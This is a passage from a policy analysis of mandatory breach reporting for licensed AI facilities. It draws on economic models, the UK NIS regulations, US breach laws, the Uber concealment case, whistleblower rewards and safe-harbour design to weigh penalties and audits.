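Mandatory reporting reduces total costs in this model when breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, companies notice most breaches and the authority gives good advice. Otherwise it can do more harm than good. Breaches can spread fairly easily between AI facilities, since many of them use the same software and suppliers and attract the same intruders. But reporting is expensive for them unless the license keeps reports confidential.

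Laube and Böhme doubt that enforcement is practical across a whole economy. If the sanction equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed 40,000 audits. This objection mostly doesn't apply to licensed facilities, because inspecting half of 50 facilities takes 25 visits.

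The assumption that audits always succeed is a bigger problem for AI facilities, because copying a model can leave little trace. If an inspection has a 20 percent chance of uncovering a concealed theft, inspecting every facility once would uncover only about one in five.

Audits in the model also can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. An honest operator might report every breach it finds but miss 20 percent of them, the rate the model's figures assume. With the $450 million sanction, it would still lose $10 million per breach on average (20% × 10% × $500 million). The actual miss rate may be higher, since outsiders were the first to notice 48 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. At that rate, the expected loss would be $24 million.

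### How reporting can divert effort

A company that faces punishment for breaches it fails to notice has a reason to look harder for them. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models this choice and finds that companies spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Some enforcement practices can shift spending back toward prevention. In the first model, too many audits can also make companies spend more on security overall than it is worth to society.

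Overspending on detection seems a tolerable risk for AI facilities. Intruders and insiders have gone unnoticed for months, and the harm from a stolen model could far exceed its owner's loss. It would be more worrying if an operator hired people to write reports instead of replacing a weak lock.

Companies might also rely on other companies' warnings and neglect their own defenses. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) describes a 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues. In the model, mandatory sharing reduces security spending but can still leave society better off because companies learn from each other. Companies don't share voluntarily without an extra incentive, such as being charged for the losses of another member of their sharing group.

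A license could require an operator that hid a breach to pay for losses elsewhere that a timely warning would have prevented. That would increase the penalty for hiding a breach, but the penalty would apply only if someone discovered it.

### Britain's missing reports

The UK has required companies to report incidents to regulators since May 2018 under its Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which cover transport, energy, water, health, digital infrastructure and some online services. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident that seriously disrupts their service, and the most serious violations can bring fines of up to £17 million.

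The UK government expected about 39 reports a year under its 2018 network security regulations. Its *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022) counted 13 in 2019 and 12 in 2020 from 605 regulated organizations, or about one report a year for every 50 organizations. The number rose to 22 in 2021, according to the UK technology department's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

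The high reporting threshold is probably the main reason so few incidents were reported. Seven of nine regulators thought it was too high, and operators might not have to report ransomware that didn't interrupt a service. The 2023 attacks through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, affected British businesses but were not reportable, according to the government's assessment. Ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation, because 93 percent of the essential-service operators that answered a survey knew the thresholds.

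Fear of fines may also have discouraged reporting. The 2022 review found signs of this, even though reporting an incident is not in itself grounds for a fine. Organizations informally told the National Cyber Security Centre, which offers help, about far more incidents than they formally reported. Companies may be more open with a body that doesn't punish them, but the high threshold for formal reports could also explain the difference. It is similarly unclear why nuclear operators have not used the NRC's cyber rule.

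The review also cites a survey commissioned by the consultancy Bridewell, in which 86 percent of critical infrastructure organizations had detected an attack in the past year. Of those, 93 percent had suffered at least one successful attack. These figures imply that 80 percent of organizations had a successful attack, compared with roughly 2 percent that filed an official report. Many of the attacks were surely minor, so the gap does not measure concealment.

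### Did British security improve?

Among operators of essential services that answered the government's survey on the NIS Regulations, 51 percent said they had strengthened existing policies because of the regulations, and 71 percent reported more support from their boards. But only 14 percent of the organizations surveyed responded, and the more diligent ones may have been more likely to do so.

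Even if the survey answers are accurate, reporting may not have caused the improvements. The regulations also require companies to protect their systems, and 85 percent of the operators surveyed had been making improvements before the rules took effect. Many also cited data protection law as a reason for acting. Regulators thought the rules mainly sped up work that companies would have done anyway.

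The reviews also do not establish whether the regulations prevented any incidents. According to the UK government's *NIS Directive and NIS Regulations 2018*, the first review, from May 2020, found it was too early to assess the long-term effect. The second review concluded that nobody could estimate how many incidents would have happened without the rules.

The UK government now wants more reports and stronger penalties. DSIT argues that data centers have "little to no incentive" to reveal weaknesses and outages, especially when their competitors don't. It also says regulators consider the maximum fine of £17 million too low to deter violations in every sector. If regulators discovered one concealed incident in ten, that fine would deter concealment only by companies for which reporting would cost less than £1.7 million.

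The UK's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow higher fines. It was close to the end of its passage on November 24, 2026, when the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Consumer breach laws and identity theft

American states are better suited to statistical study because they adopted breach notification laws at different times. These laws require companies to tell people when their personal information has been stolen. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 to compare the change in identity theft after a state adopted a law with trends in other states. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average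 of 6.1 percent.

The study's estimate of how much breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft changed considerably between versions. The 2008 draft found "no statistically significant effect", according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). The security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an interim version, with data through 2007, put the reduction at about 2 percent. A small benefit is plausible, but the precise figure doesn't deserve much confidence.

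Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission are also an imperfect measure. A letter about a breach may prompt people to check their bank statements, notice an old fraud and report it. The law would then increase complaints even if it prevented some thefts.

An average can also hide large differences between state laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later study by Aniket Kesari, which uses Federal Trade Commission complaint data going back to 2000. It compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states. Kesari also distinguishes laws by who can enforce them, whether companies must notify regulators, and how likely harm must be before a company has to give notice. A facility license would involve the same choices, so whether breach laws work may be too broad a question.

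*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of state data breach notification laws "far from settled", even though every US state now has one. It says the laws are meant to improve security mainly by making companies fear losing customers and reputation.

### How much carries over to AI facilities?

Consumer breach laws work partly by letting victims protect themselves. Someone whose card number is stolen can cancel the card, but a developer can't disable a stolen copy of its model. The developer can replace passwords and encryption keys, which helps only if the thief still needs them. Much of the benefit of notification would therefore have to come from warning other facilities, an effect the identity theft studies don't measure.

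Confidentiality could increase reporting, but a confidential report does little harm to a company's reputation, so the company could have less incentive to prevent breaches. The regulator would have to restore that incentive with inspections and orders to fix security flaws.

The encryption exemption in the consumer laws does seem useful. California's original law required notice only when the stolen data was unencrypted, which gave companies a reason to encrypt it. Grading the theft of encrypted weights as less serious, as the illustrative list for AI facilities does, would give operators a similar reason to encrypt them.

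Licensed AI facilities will probably never have enough breaches to produce statistics like those on identity theft. If ten facilities together had one serious breach a year, and a reporting rule reduced that by 30 percent, researchers would need roughly 150 years of records before the rule and another 150 after it to detect the change reliably by the usual statistical standards. Regulators will have to rely on indirect measures, such as how quickly operators notice staged intrusions and how many facilities fix a flaw after a warning.

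### Subpoenas and fines

Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, CISA can request information from a company if it has "reason to believe" that the company failed to report an incident or ransom payment. If the company doesn't respond, CISA can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can seek a contempt order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

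These powers are useful when a breach has already leaked to the press or caused an outage, but they do little about a theft that nobody outside the company suspects. They also put more pressure on a company that refuses to answer than on one that waits to be asked. The penalty for initial silence in the reporting inequality is close to zero if the company cooperates as soon as CISA contacts it. A facility license should therefore penalize the failure to report, even if the company later cooperates.

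Concealing a breach led to penalties for both Uber and its security chief. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret until new management disclosed it a year later. The company paid $148 million to settle with the states. A jury convicted its former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to probation.

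The settlement was large, but less than a third of the $500 million in the invented example. Sullivan's conviction may have made a stronger impression on other security chiefs, since executives don't personally pay most corporate fines. A license could require a named executive to certify each year that the operator has reported every breach it knows about. The executive should be liable only for knowingly false certifications, because liability for honest mistakes would lead security staff to consult a lawyer before investigating a possible breach.

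### Inspections that can find silence

Regulators can inspect some facilities more often than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a mathematical study of misreporting, the chance of an audit depends on what each party reports. A regulator could look more closely at an operator that reports far fewer incidents than others with similar equipment. That operator might have better security, so a low count should lead to an inspection but not a penalty.

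Inspecting only the AI facilities that report breaches would be a mistake, because it would make silence the safer choice for operators. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models banks reporting suspected money laundering, finds that truthful reporting depends on whether its rewards exceed the costs of compliance and the harm from revealing information. The model also assumes that audits and investigations reveal the truth without depending on a particular bank's reports.

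Good records can help inspectors tell whether an operator hid a breach or didn't know about it. If a log shows that staff identified a breach and managers decided not to report it, the regulator can impose the full penalty. If no alarm went off, the regulator should ask whether the operator had the monitoring that its license required. Without that requirement, an operator could avoid the full penalty by not monitoring for breaches.

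The regulator could also test operators directly. A licensed team could try to copy a dummy model, with only the tenant and one senior manager at the facility knowing about the test. If the team copied dummy models in ten tests, and staff noticed six of the thefts and reported five, the regulator would know that detection was a bigger problem than concealment. Operators might start reporting real incidents because they suspect a test, which would be acceptable.

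### Employees who speak up

Employees may be the best source of information about a concealed breach, because hiding one usually requires several people to keep quiet. Suppose 20 people know about it and each independently has a 3 percent chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. Including the 10 percent chance of discovery by other means, the overall chance of discovery is 51 percent. The penalty needed to deter concealment then falls from $500 million to about $98 million.

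The calculation is optimistic because colleagues influence each other and may all be afraid of the same boss. An operator could also restrict who knows about a breach, although that would make the breach harder to fix.

Whistleblower protections have to cover the people likely to learn of a breach. California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It generally would not cover a cloud provider's network engineer or a contractor's security guard, though either might be the first to see evidence of a theft. A facility license should protect everyone who works at the site, including contractors, and give them a secure way to reach the regulator. Otherwise, workers who know of an unrepaired weakness may have to choose between staying silent and telling a journalist.

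Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But if operators were fined for each day of a violation, the reward would grow daily too, giving employees a reason to wait. At 10 percent of a $1 million daily fine, each day of delay would add $100,000. The SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, and an AI regulator would need the same power.

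### Safe harbors for prompt reports

A safe harbor reduces the penalties that operators risk by reporting a breach. British organizations' fear of fines suggests that a general assurance isn't enough, so a license should state exactly which penalties an operator avoids by reporting promptly.

Critics object that a safe harbor excuses negligence. An operator could leave a door unlocked for a year, report the resulting theft within an hour and escape punishment. That would be unfair to operators that paid for better locks, and would give all operators less reason to buy them.

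The usual reply is that the protection can cover the report but not the lapse, so the regulator could still penalize an operator for an unlocked door if inspectors proved it from other records. This is a good principle, but it helps a nervous operator less than it seems to, because inspectors can use the report to decide where to look for that proof.

Suppose the fine for the unlocked door is $30 million, and inspectors would find the problem 20 percent of the time without a report and 90 percent of the time with one. The operator's expected fine is $6 million if it stays silent and $27 million if it reports. Reporting therefore adds $21 million to the expected fine, even if nobody ever quotes the report.

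A partial discount could solve most of this. If a prompt report cut the fine for the door by 75 percent, the expected fine after reporting would be $6.75 million (90% × $7.5 million), close to the $6 million for staying silent. The operator would still pay for its negligence, but reporting would add little to the expected fine. As critics say, an operator that would have reported anyway would get off more lightly, but that seems acceptable in exchange for learning about breaches that others would have hidden.

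The discount shouldn't apply if managers knowingly left the door unlocked, or if the operator reported only after learning that an inspector or employee was about to expose the breach. It also shouldn't limit the regulator's power to order the door locked the day it learns of the problem, whatever it later decides about the fine.
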